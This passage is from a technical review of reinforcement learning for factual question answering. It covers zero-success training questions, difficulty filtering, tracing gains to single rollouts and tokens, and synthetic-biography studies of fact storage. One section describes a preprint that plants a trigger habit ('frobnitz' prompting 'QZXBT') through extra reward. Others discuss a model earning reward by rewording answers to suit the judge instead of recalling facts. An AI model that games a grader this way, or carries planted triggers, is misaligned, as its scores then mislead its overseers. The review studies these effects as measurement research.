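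Random rewards could still explain part of the gain. By strengthening the model's usual behaviour, they could make its answers shorter or more definite, which the judge might accept more readily. This would not turn a wrong name into the right one, since the wrong name is already more likely. The effect of random rewards may also depend on the questions. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave random rewards to an OLMo-2 model for its responses to meaningless strings of tokens. The model's final accuracy in mathematics differed greatly depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a maths problem.

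A direct test would train three models on the same zero-group questions. The first would get the usual reward, the second a random reward given equally often, and the third a reward for giving a chosen wrong name. The difference in accuracy between the first two models would show how much the correct answers contribute.

### Faulty references in the zero group

The zero group also needs to be checked for questions that only appear hard. Questions with faulty reference answers probably contribute little to training, because the model seldom produces the faulty answer that would earn a reward. Removing them might make the zero group look more useful, since more of the training would go to questions the model can learn from.

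It is a more serious problem when the judge rejects correct answers because of their wording. The model may eventually word such an answer differently and earn a reward, which would look just like the model finding a fact that was hard for it to recall. But the model has learned a way to word answers, which it can use on every held-out question.

This could affect a noticeable part of the group. In the human check, 11 of the 55 untrained-model answers that the judge rejected were correct. The share may be lower in the zero group, because a question is included only if the judge rejects all 128 samples. Reading the rejected samples for a few hundred of these questions would give an estimate of how many are affected, and training again without the affected questions would show how much of the 83 per cent remains.

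### Teaching other facts and being easy to repair

Training on accessible facts brought the smallest gain. This seems to conflict with the repair rates on test questions, which rise steeply with accessibility.

A repair rate describes what happens to test questions, whichever questions the model trained on, while a recovered gain measures how much a set of training questions improves accuracy on the whole test. Suppose training raises the correct answer's score by 1 relative to the strongest wrong answer on every test question. A correct answer that was behind by 0.5 would now rank first, but one that was behind by 3 would not. The nearly accessible facts would therefore improve most, whether the training questions were easy or hard.

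The groups also contain different kinds of question, although the same sample counts define them. The repair rates cover only questions that the model got wrong with greedy decoding, so an accessible question in that set is a near miss. The accessible training questions include all those with at least 65 correct samples, and the model already answers most of them correctly. At a success rate of 95 per cent, 77 per cent of groups of five answers are entirely correct and so give no reward signal.

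### The contrast with supervised fine-tuning

Training on the zero group helps in reinforcement learning, although training on the facts Gekhman and colleagues classed as Unknown did harm in supervised fine-tuning. This is probably because reinforcement learning rewards a correct answer only when the model produces it itself.

In the invented example's zero group of 1,800 questions, supervised fine-tuning would train on all the reference answers, including the 1,000 the model has no chance of producing. Reinforcement learning would give no reward on those 1,000 questions and would reward correct answers to about 190 of the others. Reinforcement learning therefore filters the data without anyone having to decide which facts the model knows.

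The filter is imperfect because a lucky guess earns the same reward as a recalled fact. Rewarding lucky guesses may teach the model new facts, which puts similar facts at the same risk as in supervised fine-tuning. The penalty for moving away from the starting model could reduce that risk, as self-distillation did for Kaplan and colleagues, but its coefficient was only 0.001 in these runs.

The two lines of research also differ in the models, the questions and the definition of an unknown fact, so the contrast isn't a controlled comparison. When Yang and colleagues applied supervised fine-tuning to their full training sets, held-out accuracy on Natural Questions and TriviaQA changed by between −1.2 and +2.8 points, even though close to a fifth of the questions had no correct samples. Unknown facts in this proportion may have limited the gain, but they did not sharply reduce accuracy.

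The missing experiment is supervised fine-tuning on the zero group alone. If it lowered accuracy while reinforcement learning on the same questions raised it, the training method would be the cause of the difference. If both methods raised accuracy, the questions in the zero group would differ in kind from the Unknown facts in the earlier research.

Tang, Wang and Zhang report in *Knowledge is Not Enough* that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also change the weights in nearly perpendicular directions. This fits the idea that the two methods teach different things, but it is weak evidence because two unrelated changes to billions of weights would be nearly perpendicular by chance.

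### The case for questions of middling difficulty

Most research on difficulty in reinforcement learning concerns mathematics, and much of it recommends questions that the model answers correctly about half the time. Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, give a theoretical argument. For a question with success rate *p*, they compare the starting model with the ideal result of training, which balances reward against a penalty of strength β for moving away from the start. They state that the distance between the two satisfies

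$$\text{KL}\left(p_{\text{start}} \,\|\, p_{\text{ideal}}\right) \ge \frac{p(1-p)}{2\beta^2}.$$

The right-hand side is largest at *p* = 0.5 and zero when the model always succeeds or always fails. Bae and colleagues conclude that the model can learn most from questions it answers correctly about 50 per cent of the time.

The inequality is only an approximation, and it is a poor one when the penalty is weak. Their own exact expression for the distance is

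$$\log\left(1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta}\right) - \frac{p}{\beta}.$$

With β = 1 and *p* = 0.5, the exact distance is 0.120, slightly below the supposed minimum of 0.125. With β = 0.001, the value used in the factual experiments, it is 499, while the supposed minimum is 125,000. At this β, the exact distance peaks at 992 when the success rate is about 0.1 per cent, and it falls to 100 at 90 per cent. When the penalty is weak, the distance mostly reflects how much reward remains to be gained, which is greatest for questions the model rarely answers correctly.

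The formula describes how much a question could change the model, not how quickly training makes that change. The number of attempts limits how much of the change takes place. At a success rate of 0.1 per cent, only about one in 200 groups of five attempts contains a success, so rare answers aren't necessarily the best training material.

The practical evidence for training on problems of middling difficulty is stronger than the theory. Bae and colleagues had the model write 16 solutions to each problem during training and kept only problems whose success rate fell in a middle range. They report average improvements of 4.2 points for a model with 3 billion weights and 4.5 points for one with 7 billion.

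Their filter uses the current model's success rate, whereas accessibility is measured on the model before training. A question from the zero group may reach middling difficulty after a few successes, so some of the disagreement is about when difficulty is measured. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) also links a problem's usefulness to how solvable it is for the model at that moment. But a filter that keeps only success rates from 20 to 80 per cent would discard a group of 16 answers with one success, and according to Yang and colleagues, such groups bring rare facts within the model's reach.

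### Why hard problems help in some experiments and harm in others

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* reports the clearest conflict with the factual result. Two Qwen mathematics models gained most from problems of medium difficulty and least from problems with no success in eight attempts. Training on a mixture of easy and medium problems worked better than training on the full data, which included hard problems too.

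The researchers then trained on one problem at a time. Training on easy and medium problems usually preserved or improved accuracy on other problems. Hard problems had much more varied effects, and some lowered accuracy below its starting level. In one harmful case, the model answered a geometry problem with "40" and no reasoning. The answer happened to be correct, so training reinforced answering without reasoning.

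This danger is smaller for questions whose answer is just a name. The models in the factual experiments had to answer without reasoning, so a reward could not reinforce a faulty derivation. It could still reinforce guessing, but guessing does not lower the score when a wrong answer counts the same as no answer.

Pikus and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about mathematics. On school problems, training on the hardest tenth of examples raised the accuracy of three models by 34 to 39 points, while training on the easiest tenth raised it by 3 to 15. They advise spending a limited budget on hard examples. For one of the models, Phi-4, however, training on the hardest tenth beat training on a random tenth by only 1.1 points. They also emphasise that only the model trained on hard examples improved on a competition test, but that test had 15 questions and the improvement was one question.

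"Hard" means different things in these experiments. Pikus and colleagues chose the problems with the lowest success rates in a set that was fairly easy for their models, estimating each rate from five attempts. Their hardest tenth kept producing mixed results in 30 to 40 per cent of training steps, so the models could evidently solve many of these problems. A model with a 5 per cent success rate on a problem will fail eight attempts in a row 66 per cent of the time, which makes the problem hard by the standard of the research on single problems. The same model would succeed about six times in 128 samples, which would put the problem in Yang and colleagues' middle group.

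Results for other tasks are inconclusive. *Table-r1* (2025) trained models to answer questions about tables by writing programs. It found that a random mixture of difficulties did best, at 76.5 per cent, while easy and medium questions together reached 75.5 per cent.

Labels based on few attempts are also unreliable. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, tested a small Qwen model on 1,023 mathematics problems and classed a problem as difficult if the model solved it in at most 10 per cent of attempts. With 8 to 16 attempts per problem, two rounds of labelling produced sets of difficult problems that overlapped by only 63 to 73 per cent. They estimate that an overlap of 90 per cent would take 242 attempts. Of the 218 problems that earned no reward in at least one of five training runs, the model solved 116 at least once in a later test of 128 attempts.

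The zero group has the same weakness, even with 128 samples per question. In the invented training set, drawing the samples twice would produce two zero groups of about 1,800 questions each, which would overlap by 60 per cent on the same measure. This hardly matters for the group's average effect, but it is a reason not to treat a count of zero as a fixed property of a question.

Chakma and colleagues also re-examined problems that earlier research had called unlearnable, and found that the model did improve on them, at about a third of the rate for problems classed as learnable. Hard math problems may therefore do badly in comparisons partly because training stops too soon, and the number of attempts could explain some of the disagreement with the factual results. If it does, training with 8 attempts per question instead of 40 should reduce the zero group's recovered gain sharply and the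 middle group's much less.

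## Tracing a gain to single answers sampled during training

Training on the zero group alone recovered most of the factual gain, but the model gets no reward on a question in that group until a rollout happens to contain the right answer. If the model writes "Michio Sugeno" once in 40 attempts, that one rollout may start the whole improvement on the question. Tracing a gain to individual rollouts could therefore show more than comparing groups of questions. But the usual definitions of attribution assume a fixed set of training examples. In reinforcement learning the model generates its own training data, so removing one rollout changes later ones.

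### How removing one rollout changes later ones

In the earlier example, one success on the first pass raised the probability of a correct answer from 1 to 3 per cent. Over the remaining 35 attempts, the model would then write the name about once on average. Without that update, it would do so only about a third as often. Deleting the rollout therefore removes one reward directly and most of the later rewards indirectly. Retraining on the recorded rollouts without this one would miss the indirect loss, because it would still use later answers that the changed model might never have written.

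*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) counts later changes in training as part of a sample's effect. It compares the original training run with one that leaves out one use of the sample in one update and then continues, with the changed model sampling its own data. The effect of removing the sample is the difference between the final models of the two runs.

With GRPO, researchers who remove one answer also have to decide what happens to the rest of its group. Suppose one answer in a group of five is correct. If the program deletes only that answer's term from the update, training still makes the four wrong answers less likely. If it recalculates the advantages for the remaining four, their rewards are all equal, so the group has no effect. Setting the correct answer's reward to 0 also cancels the group's update. The measured effect of removing an answer is hard to interpret unless the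 researchers state which method they used.

### Questions, rollouts and tokens

Researchers can remove a question, along with all 40 attempts at it, by leaving it out and training again from the beginning. This doesn't work for a rollout, which is a single sampled answer, because it comes from one step of one run and a new run with a different seed will not reproduce it. Instead, researchers have to save the model just before the update that uses the rollout and continue training from there twice, once with the rollout and once without.

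A gain can be traced further, to single tokens within an answer. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, but the tokens do not contribute equally to the update. In the earlier example, "Michio" had a probability of 0.1, and "Sugeno" had a probability of 0.6 after "Michio". As a token's output score rises, its log-probability rises at a rate of one minus its probability. That rate is 0.9 for "Michio" and 0.4 for "Sugeno", so most of the update comes from the first name.

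Gradient-based scores connect the three units. Let *g* be the gradient of whatever the researchers want to explain, such as the margin between the right and wrong answers to a held-out question. To first order, the score of rollout *i* is

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\sum_t g^\top \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t}),$$

so the token scores add up to the rollout's score, and the scores of a question's rollouts add up to the question's. The effects of actually removing them need not add up, because rollouts can overlap in what they teach, just as other training examples can.

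### Scores for one round of training

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoid the problem of later rollouts by analysing one round at a time. In each round of PPO, the older algorithm that uses a second network to predict rewards, the program collects a batch of data with the current model and then updates the model several times on it. The batch stays fixed during the round, so ordinary attribution applies. The researchers score each record, which is one action in one situation, with TracIn, counting only the updates in that round. The score compares the gradient of PPO's objective for the record with the gradient of a target, which can be either the log-probability of a chosen action or a stand-in for the total reward. The stand-in is the average of the log-probabilities of the batch's actions, each multiplied by the action's advantage.

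They tested the scores on six simulated tasks, including crossing a frozen lake on a grid, driving on a motorway and landing a spacecraft. The most harmful records tended to have inaccurate advantages. On the frozen lake, good moves sometimes had negative advantages and bad moves positive ones. GRPO has no second network that could make such errors, but a judge that rejects a correct name because of its wording would produce the same kind of record.

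For the retraining check, Hu and colleagues removed the records with negative scores from a single round and trained again from the weights at the start of that round. Across three seeds, this usually improved the total reward. When they filtered records throughout training, they matched the performance of ordinary runs in 20 to 67 per cent fewer rounds. Removing records at random gave worse results than removing none. In a test on reducing toxic text from GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion weights, filtering cut the running time to about a quarter.

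These results show that the scores can be used to find a harmful set of records within a round, but not that each record has the effect its score predicts. Removing every record with a negative score was often worse than removing only some of them. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a record's score doesn't clearly correspond to what would have happened without that record.

In *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026) adapted the approach to language models that reason in writing. Their target is the gradient of the supervised fine-tuning loss on a separate validation set of reference solutions. They score each rollout by the product of its PPO gradient and the target gradient, then discard rollouts with negative scores and weight the rest in proportion to their scores.

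The experiments used five models of 1 to 8 billion weights, trained on mathematics, physics and everyday reasoning. The method did significantly better than the alternatives in 36 of 45 comparisons. For Llama-3-8B on school mathematics, the share of sampled answers that were correct rose from 55.7 per cent with ordinary PPO to 68.3 per cent with the method. The share of problems with at least one correct answer among eight samples rose much less, from 87.6 to 90.4 per cent. Correct answers with negative scores had flawed reasoning more often than those with positive scores.

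Shu and colleagues tested the scores by training again with half the rollouts discarded at random, which gave worse results. This supports using the scores to filter rollouts, but it is weaker evidence about individual rollouts, because the full method also reweights the ones it keeps, and removing the reweighting lowered accuracy too.

This score would be more relevant to held-out questions if its target were a validation set of factual questions instead of the training batch itself. The supervised loss is still an imperfect target because it can fall without any answer becoming correct.

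In *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) filter rollouts without a validation set. They assume that most rollouts in a batch push the weights in a useful direction, and discard any whose gradient points against the batch's average. They report better performance with PPO, GRPO and DPO. But the average includes the rollout being tested, so a rollout with a large gradient can pass even if it points against the others. Suppose that, in a batch of four, one rollout's gradient has a squared length of 9 and its dot products with the other three gradients add up to −6. Its score, the dot product with the batch's average, is (9 − 6)/4, or 0.75, so the method keeps it. If the average covered only the other three, the score would be −6/3, or −2, and the method would discard it.

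Jia and colleagues found that excluding the rollout from its own comparison worked better in most settings. This choice could matter a great deal for rare facts, because a lone correct answer has a large gradient. The rest of the batch concerns other questions, so there is no strong reason to expect its gradient to point in a similar direction.

### Following the effect into later rounds

Short-term scores can have the wrong sign. In the spacecraft task, Liu and colleagues found samples that seemed harmful over the next updates but helped over a longer period. The short-term score for a rare correct name could also be misleading, since the name's first effect is small and its later effect depends on whether the model writes it again.

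Their method follows the displacement of the weights, δ, through the rest of training. In simplified notation, each update *j* in a later round changes it according to

$$\delta_j = (I - \eta H_j)\,\delta_{j-1} + B_j\,\delta_0, \qquad B_j = -\frac{\eta}{b}\sum_x \nabla_\theta \ell(x)\, \nabla_\theta \log P(x)^\top.$$

The first term is the same as in supervised unrolling and describes how the displacement shrinks or persists. The second term describes how the displacement changes the sampling. δ₀ is the displacement at the start of the round, when the model collects its data, *b* is the batch size, and *P*(*x*) is the probability of collecting sample *x*. The product of ∇log *P*(*x*) and δ₀ estimates how much more or less likely the displaced model would be to produce *x*, and *B* adjusts *x*'s effect on the weights accordingly.

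Liu and colleagues checked the scores by removing random subsets of the data, training again with newly sampled data, and measuring the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects. On two tasks with simulated walking robots, the correlations were 0.19 and 0.22, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn. Leaving out the sampling term changed the results by at most 0.001, and the researchers prove the term stays relatively small under certain conditions, including a learning rate that falls from round to round.

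This is so far the closest match between a score and a retraining test in reinforcement learning, but correlations of about 0.2 leave most of the ranking unexplained. The test also covered only two consecutive rounds, while in the Rosenblatt example the effect of sampling builds up over eight passes. The sampling term would be hard to estimate there because it uses only samples from the recorded run. It can change the weight of a name the model wrote, but it cannot add a name that only the changed model would have written.

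### Choosing questions from old answers

Scoring questions during training is slow because the model must first answer each one several times. In *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) timed the steps for a model with 1.5 billion weights. Sampling answers for one batch took 320 seconds, and computing and applying the gradients took 36. They therefore collected answers to every question once, before training, and reused them.

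For each old answer, the program calculates the gradient with the current weights and multiplies it by the ratio of the answer's current token probabilities to its token probabilities at the start. A question's score is the cosine similarity between its average gradient and that of a validation set. Every 100 or 200 steps, the program rescores all the training questions and trains the model on the highest-scoring tenth.

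The tasks were all in mathematics, with up to 47,000 training problems. The table shows the average accuracy of the model with 1.5 billion weights on two tests. The researchers drew the validation questions from these tests and excluded those questions from the scoring.

| Training questions | Accuracy after 500 steps | Accuracy after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| All | 68.0% | 69.4% |
| Random tenth in each phase | 67.3% | 68.0% |
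| Highest-scoring tenth in each phase | 69.5% | 70.3% |

The method matched ordinary training in 2.66 times fewer steps. It also beat training on a random tenth by about 2 points, a control that rules out the smaller training set itself as the cause. Zhu and colleagues did not check whether removing particular questions had the effects that their scores predicted. They compared the old-answer gradients with gradients from fresh answers on 50 problems. Most pairs pointed in broadly similar directions, but the lists of each problem's closest matches agreed only 29 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent expected by chance.

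A more basic obstacle for factual questions is that if all the old answers to a question are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question has no gradient. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this and filter such questions out. A question with no correct answer in 128 samples would almost always be among them, even if the model learned to answer it during training. The method would discard nearly the whole group that Yang and colleagues found most useful. Adding the reference answer to the collected ones would give these questions a gradient, but the score would then describe training on an answer the model did not write.

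### The effect of one update on other questions

Researchers can also observe an update's effects directly. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, compare the log-probability of an answer *y*′ to another question *x*′ before and after an update. For a small step of size η on a rollout *y* with advantage *A*, the change is approximately

$$\Delta \log p_\theta(y' \mid x') \approx \eta\, A\; \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)^\top\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y' \mid x').$$

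The left-hand side can be computed from the two model versions' probabilities alone, without gradients. But it measures the effect of a whole batch, so it cannot separate the effects of individual rollouts in that batch.

Researchers trained two Qwen mathematics models and a Llama model on about 40,000 problems. They tracked the probability of correct solutions that the models had written to other problems before this training. As training went on, updates increasingly lowered that probability. For the smaller Qwen model, average accuracy rose, but pass@256 fell below its starting level after about 300 steps. Across pairs of checkpoints, larger falls in probability were associated with larger falls in pass@k.

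Such side effects could determine whether a rare fact is ever rewarded. If an update on another question lowers the log-probability of "Michio Sugeno" by 0.1, it multiplies the probability by about 0.9. Ten such updates would lower the probability from 1 per cent to 0.37 per cent, and the chance of sampling the name at least once in 35 attempts from 30 to 12 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this is typical, because questions the model already answers well produce most of the learning signal, and training on them suppresses rarer correct answers.

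The retraining experiment used only problems the model failed with greedy decoding, and penalized the model for forgetting solutions it had produced before training. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 7-billion-weight model's pass@256 was 66.9 per cent before training, 60.7 after ordinary GRPO and 71.7 after the new method. Single-attempt accuracy was about the same for GRPO and the new method. Because the new method changes both the problems and the penalty, this comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from leaving out the easy problems.

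The zero-group run in the factual experiments had no easy questions either, so they could not dominate its training in this way. That may partly explain why its rewards kept rising. Nguyen and colleagues' measure would be simple to apply to facts, because the correct answer is a short, known name. Recording the probability of each held-out reference answer after every update would show which batches helped.

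### A planted habit with a known cause

None of these methods has a list of the rollouts that caused the change. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) created one by planting a habit in a model. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher and covers only one small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, but it includes controls that the larger studies lack.

The habit was to answer prompts containing the invented word "frobnitz" with another invented word, "QZXBT". Nautiyal first fine-tuned the model on ten examples to link the two words weakly, then trained it with GRPO for 1,000 steps. During the first 200 steps, a randomly chosen half of the rollouts could earn a large extra reward for containing QZXBT. The rollouts that earned it are the known cause, and the habit's strength is the share of 20 test prompts for which the model produces the word. The set-up resembles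 improved recall in one respect, since reinforcement learning strengthens a link that earlier training had put in the weights.

Retraining confirmed the cause in an earlier, closely matched version of the experiment, in which the extra reward was available throughout training. With three seeds, removing the rewarded rollouts lowered the habit's strength by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30, or 7, 3 and 6 of the 20 prompts. Removing the same number of other rollouts changed nothing. The contrast is clear, although the earlier runs lacked some of the checks on the training process that Nautiyal later added.

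Nautiyal then asked whether gradient methods could find the responsible rollouts in the main runs. The table shows precision. If n rollouts earned the extra reward, precision is the share of the n top-ranked rollouts that earned it.

| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity to the habit | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| TracIn | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Version of TRAK | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
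| Gradient size alone | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Chance | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The targeted methods scored more than four times the chance level, but so did gradient size, which contains no information about the habit. GRPO makes no update when all the rewards in a group are equal, and the extra reward made many groups unequal, so a large gradient marked the steps in which the extra reward had an effect. Among the early steps that changed the weights, every method scored close to chance. These scores used one gradient for each step, so they could not have distinguished between rollouts in the same step.

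### Fluency, gradient size and single tokens

Nautiyal also computed gradients for separate rollouts. The logs did not contain the original text, so he had the partly trained models write new answers. He then measured how often a method ranked an answer with QZXBT above an answer from the same group without it. Ranking at random would score 0.5.

The confound here was fluency, the average probability the model assigns to the words of an answer. By this stage, 82 to 93 per cent of the answers contained QZXBT, so an answer without it was unusual and had a low probability. A method could therefore seem to detect the habit when it was only detecting typical answers. In one comparison, fluency alone scored 0.72 and gradient similarity scored 0.67.

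The next table shows the results after correcting for fluency. The last two columns come from a separate test on the gradient of the QZXBT token alone. They give the cosine similarity between that gradient and a target gradient, which Nautiyal took either from the word's position in real answers or from an artificial answer that began with the word.

| Seed | Ranking by gradient direction | Ranking by gradient size | Token similarity, real answers | Token similarity, artificial answer |
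|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.23 | −0.03 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.30 | −0.11 |

The direction test failed with the first seed, and the size test failed with the second. Even with the same model, using a new set of answers lowered the second seed's direction score from 0.62 to 0.53, which is indistinguishable from chance. A study with one seed and one set of answers could have reported either success or failure.

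The token result was steadier, with positive similarity for all three seeds when the target came from real answers. In a whole rollout, the gradients of the other words outweigh this signal. The artificial answer failed as a target because the token appeared in a different context there. The test covers only one invented token, and similar gradients do not prove that the rollouts containing it caused the habit.

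Both confounds would take a different form in factual training. Suppose each answer is a single token, and the model gives the usual wrong name a probability of 0.9 and the correct one 0.01. In a group with one success, the correct rollout's gradient with respect to the model's output scores is about fifty times as large as a wrong rollout's. Ranking by gradient size would put the rare correct answers first, whether or not they helped with any other question. The fluency confound would be reversed at first, because the correct answers are improbable, and would change direction as the model learned them.

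The token signal may be easier to use when answers are short. The models that Yang and colleagues trained reply with little more than the name, so few other words can obscure its signal. Ma and Hewitt train models to reason first, so the name is a small part of a much longer text.

### Withholding the reward for rare correct answers

None of these attribution studies tested factual recall, and no work published up to early October 2026 appears to have traced a factual gain to single rollouts. Doing so would require little beyond Yang and colleagues' set-up.

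The first step is an ordinary training run on the full data that saves the text, reward and advantage of every rollout. In the invented training set with 1,800 zero-group questions, the model would produce about 220 correct answers to those questions if its chance of answering each one correctly never changed. People could read all 220 and mark the ones that earned a reward only because of a change in wording. The real list would be longer because the model learns during training, but people could read a sample of it instead.

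The second step is to train the model again and give a reward of 0 to correct answers on zero-group questions. This second run will not repeat the logged rollouts, so the program has to apply the rule as answers appear. For comparison, a third run withholds the same number of rewards on each pass as the second, but for questions outside the zero group.

The comparison should use only groups with a single correct answer. Setting that answer's reward to 0 gives every answer in the group the same reward, which cancels the group's update, as in the zero group. In a group with three correct answers, withholding the reward for one would change its advantage from +0.82 to −0.82, and training would push the model away from a correct name. Choosing rollouts with similar gradient sizes would also help separate the effect of rare facts from that of large updates.

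Each version needs several seeds. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 0.3 points with five runs of each, so an effect of 1 point would be visible. Accuracy should be measured on held-out questions, because the second version will almost certainly do worse on the zero-group questions. A larger loss in the second version than in the third would be evidence that rare correct answers contribute more than an equal number of other rewards. Similar losses would suggest that their rarity doesn't matter.

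Withholding every reward on the zero group has nearly the same effect as removing those questions, so this comparison links the gain to questions more than to rollouts. A further run could withhold the reward for only the first success on each question and still reward later ones. If accuracy hardly fell, later successes could replace the first, and crediting the gain to a particular rollout would make little sense.

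Researchers could use the same set-up to test the scores. They would withhold the rewards for a random half of the rare successes, retrain, and repeat this with other random halves to check whether accuracy falls more when the withheld half has a higher total score. They should test ranking by gradient size in the same way, and a targeted score would have to predict the drops in accuracy better than gradient size does.

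## Why training on one fact improves answers about another

Llama's 16-point gain on Natural Questions came entirely from held-out questions, so the training examples behind it cannot have supplied the answers. Even a perfect ranking of rollouts by their effect on that gain would not explain why rewarding the model for one name makes it more likely to answer a different question with a different name.

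### The source of a fact and the source of its recall

A correct answer to a held-out question usually depends on two stages of training. Pretraining text puts the fact in the weights, and a later example makes the fact easier to produce. The table uses the PopQA question "What is George Rankin's occupation?" to show how the two combine. It gives invented probabilities of the correct answer, "politician", for four versions of one model.

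| Pretraining data | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| With the documents about Rankin | 5% | 60% |
| Without them | 1% | 2% |

Reinforcement learning adds 55 points if the model was trained on documents about Rankin and 1 point if it wasn't. The documents add 4 points without reinforcement learning and 58 points with it, so most of the final probability depends on combining the two.

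Comparing the rows of the table shows where the model learned a fact, and comparing the columns shows what led it to recall that fact. Yang and colleagues varied only the later stage, so the gains they recovered concern recall alone. Someone would need the documents to find out why a model learned something false, but would need the later examples to get more correct answers from an existing model.

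### Training on one question set and testing on another

The simplest explanation for the gain is that reinforcement learning improves a general ability to recall facts. Yang and colleagues tested how general the gain is by training models on one question set and testing them on another, after deleting test questions about facts in the training set. Qwen improved on every pairing of Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, and Llama and OLMo improved on almost every one. Training on these sets consistently helped little on SimpleQA.

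The transfer makes it unlikely that the models learned only patterns specific to one question set. For example, knowing which occupations are common in PopQA's answers would help little with a question about the last moon landing.

However, a change in how the model words its answers could transfer just as easily. Every set used the same judge and the same prompt, which asked for a single entity, so wording that the judge accepts on TriviaQA should also earn credit on Natural Questions. People would have to regrade the answers from the transfer experiments to separate better recall from better wording.

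The failure on SimpleQA doesn't settle the matter either. Yang and colleagues attribute it to questions that go beyond what these models know, but better wording would also help only where the model has the right fact. At the judge's error rates in the human check, a change in form would raise a score of 5 per cent by about 0.7 points, or 16 questions, which would be hard to see.

### Invented people with known biographies

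It is hard to know exactly what a model read about real facts during pretraining. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer, and a place of work determined by the employer. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born in Princeton, studied communications and worked for Meta. Apart from the place of work, no fact could be worked out from another, so *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) adapted the design to study recall separately from reasoning.

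After pretraining the model on the biographies, the researchers fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people and tested it on questions about the other half. The model had therefore read the answers to the test questions, though it had not been fine-tuned on those questions.

When each person had one biography, with the facts always in the same order, the model answered 9.7 per cent of the test questions correctly. It could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly, and it had learned the answers for the people in the fine-tuning data. More training on the same biographies didn't solve the problem, even for a model with 682 million weights that was trained on each one 1,350 times. With five biographies per person, in varied wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6 per cent. Always giving the most common answer would score about 3 per cent, so guessing cannot explain the rise.

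Probes of the model's internal numbers suggest a reason. When each person had one biography, a simple classifier could predict the employer about 2 per cent of the time until the model reached the words just before the employer's name, when accuracy jumped to almost 100 per cent. The model had learned to continue a passage using the earlier facts as cues, and the person's name alone wasn't enough for it to produce the employer. With varied biographies, the classifier could predict all six facts almost perfectly before the passage had stated any of them.

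In the experiment most relevant to held-out facts, Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people, whom they called celebrities, with five varied biographies each, while the original people still had one each. They pretrained a model on both groups and fine-tuned it only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on questions about the original people was 86.8 per cent, compared with 4.4 per cent without the celebrities. With more natural biographies, written by a Llama model, the figures were 76.3 and 10.0 per cent.

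A correct answer about Forger's employer therefore has three causes. Her own biography supplies the fact, the celebrities' biographies change how the model stores it, and the questions about celebrities teach the model to answer in the required form. Fact tracing would find only her biography. But a model retrained without the text about celebrities would lose most of its correct answers about people like her, even though that text never mentions them.

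The extra text had to resemble the biographies. When Allen-Zhu and Li replaced the celebrity biographies with general text from the WikiBook dataset, the model's English improved, but it still answered questions about the original people poorly.

Questions can also affect how a model stores facts if they come early enough in training. In another version, the model trained on all the biographies and on questions about half the people at the same time. It then correctly answered 86.6 per cent of questions about the other half, even with one biography per person. In such a case, it is hard to tell which examples taught the model a fact and which taught it to recall that fact. This is easier in the experiments by Yang and colleagues, because the models had stored their facts before reinforcement learning began.

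These results also suggest a limit to reinforcement learning. If a model can recite a fact only in its original passage, any later training on questions may fail to teach the model to answer with it. Some SimpleQA facts could be in this state, and others could be missing from the weights.

### Parts of the network that many facts share

If the same parts of a network retrieve many facts, one change to those parts can improve many answers. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, looked for such parts in an OLMo model with 7 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on invented facts such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo", then had it complete "The people in the city John Doe is from speak". Reaching the right answer, "Japanese", requires combining the new fact with one learned in pretraining.

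In a second set, the new fact came at the end of the chain. The model learned that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe and had to name the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple. The researchers recorded the right answer's rank among the possible answers, where 0 is first place. They also repeated the fine-tuning with some layers frozen.

| Layers frozen during fine-tuning | Average rank, language questions | Average rank, mayor questions |
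|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| First 24 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Last 8 | 0.1 | 6.6 |
| All (no fine-tuning) | 9.25 | 9.5 |

The model still learned every fact in the fine-tuning data when either its early or its late layers were frozen. Two models can therefore do equally well on their training facts but differ greatly in which other answers improve, so a model's accuracy on its training questions poorly predicts how much it will gain on held-out ones.

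Feng and colleagues propose that a model learns to use stored facts in this way when it reads a consequence of a fact it already knows. They tested this with two invented verbs. "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger" because the researchers had assigned the tiger to Tokyo. They trained the model on both kinds of statement for 80 people, then on only the "dax" statements for new people. The model inferred the new people's animals much better if the earlier training had presented the facts before their consequences, or mixed the two, than if it had presented the same examples with the consequences first. Some transfer remained even with the consequences first, which the proposed explanation doesn't account for.

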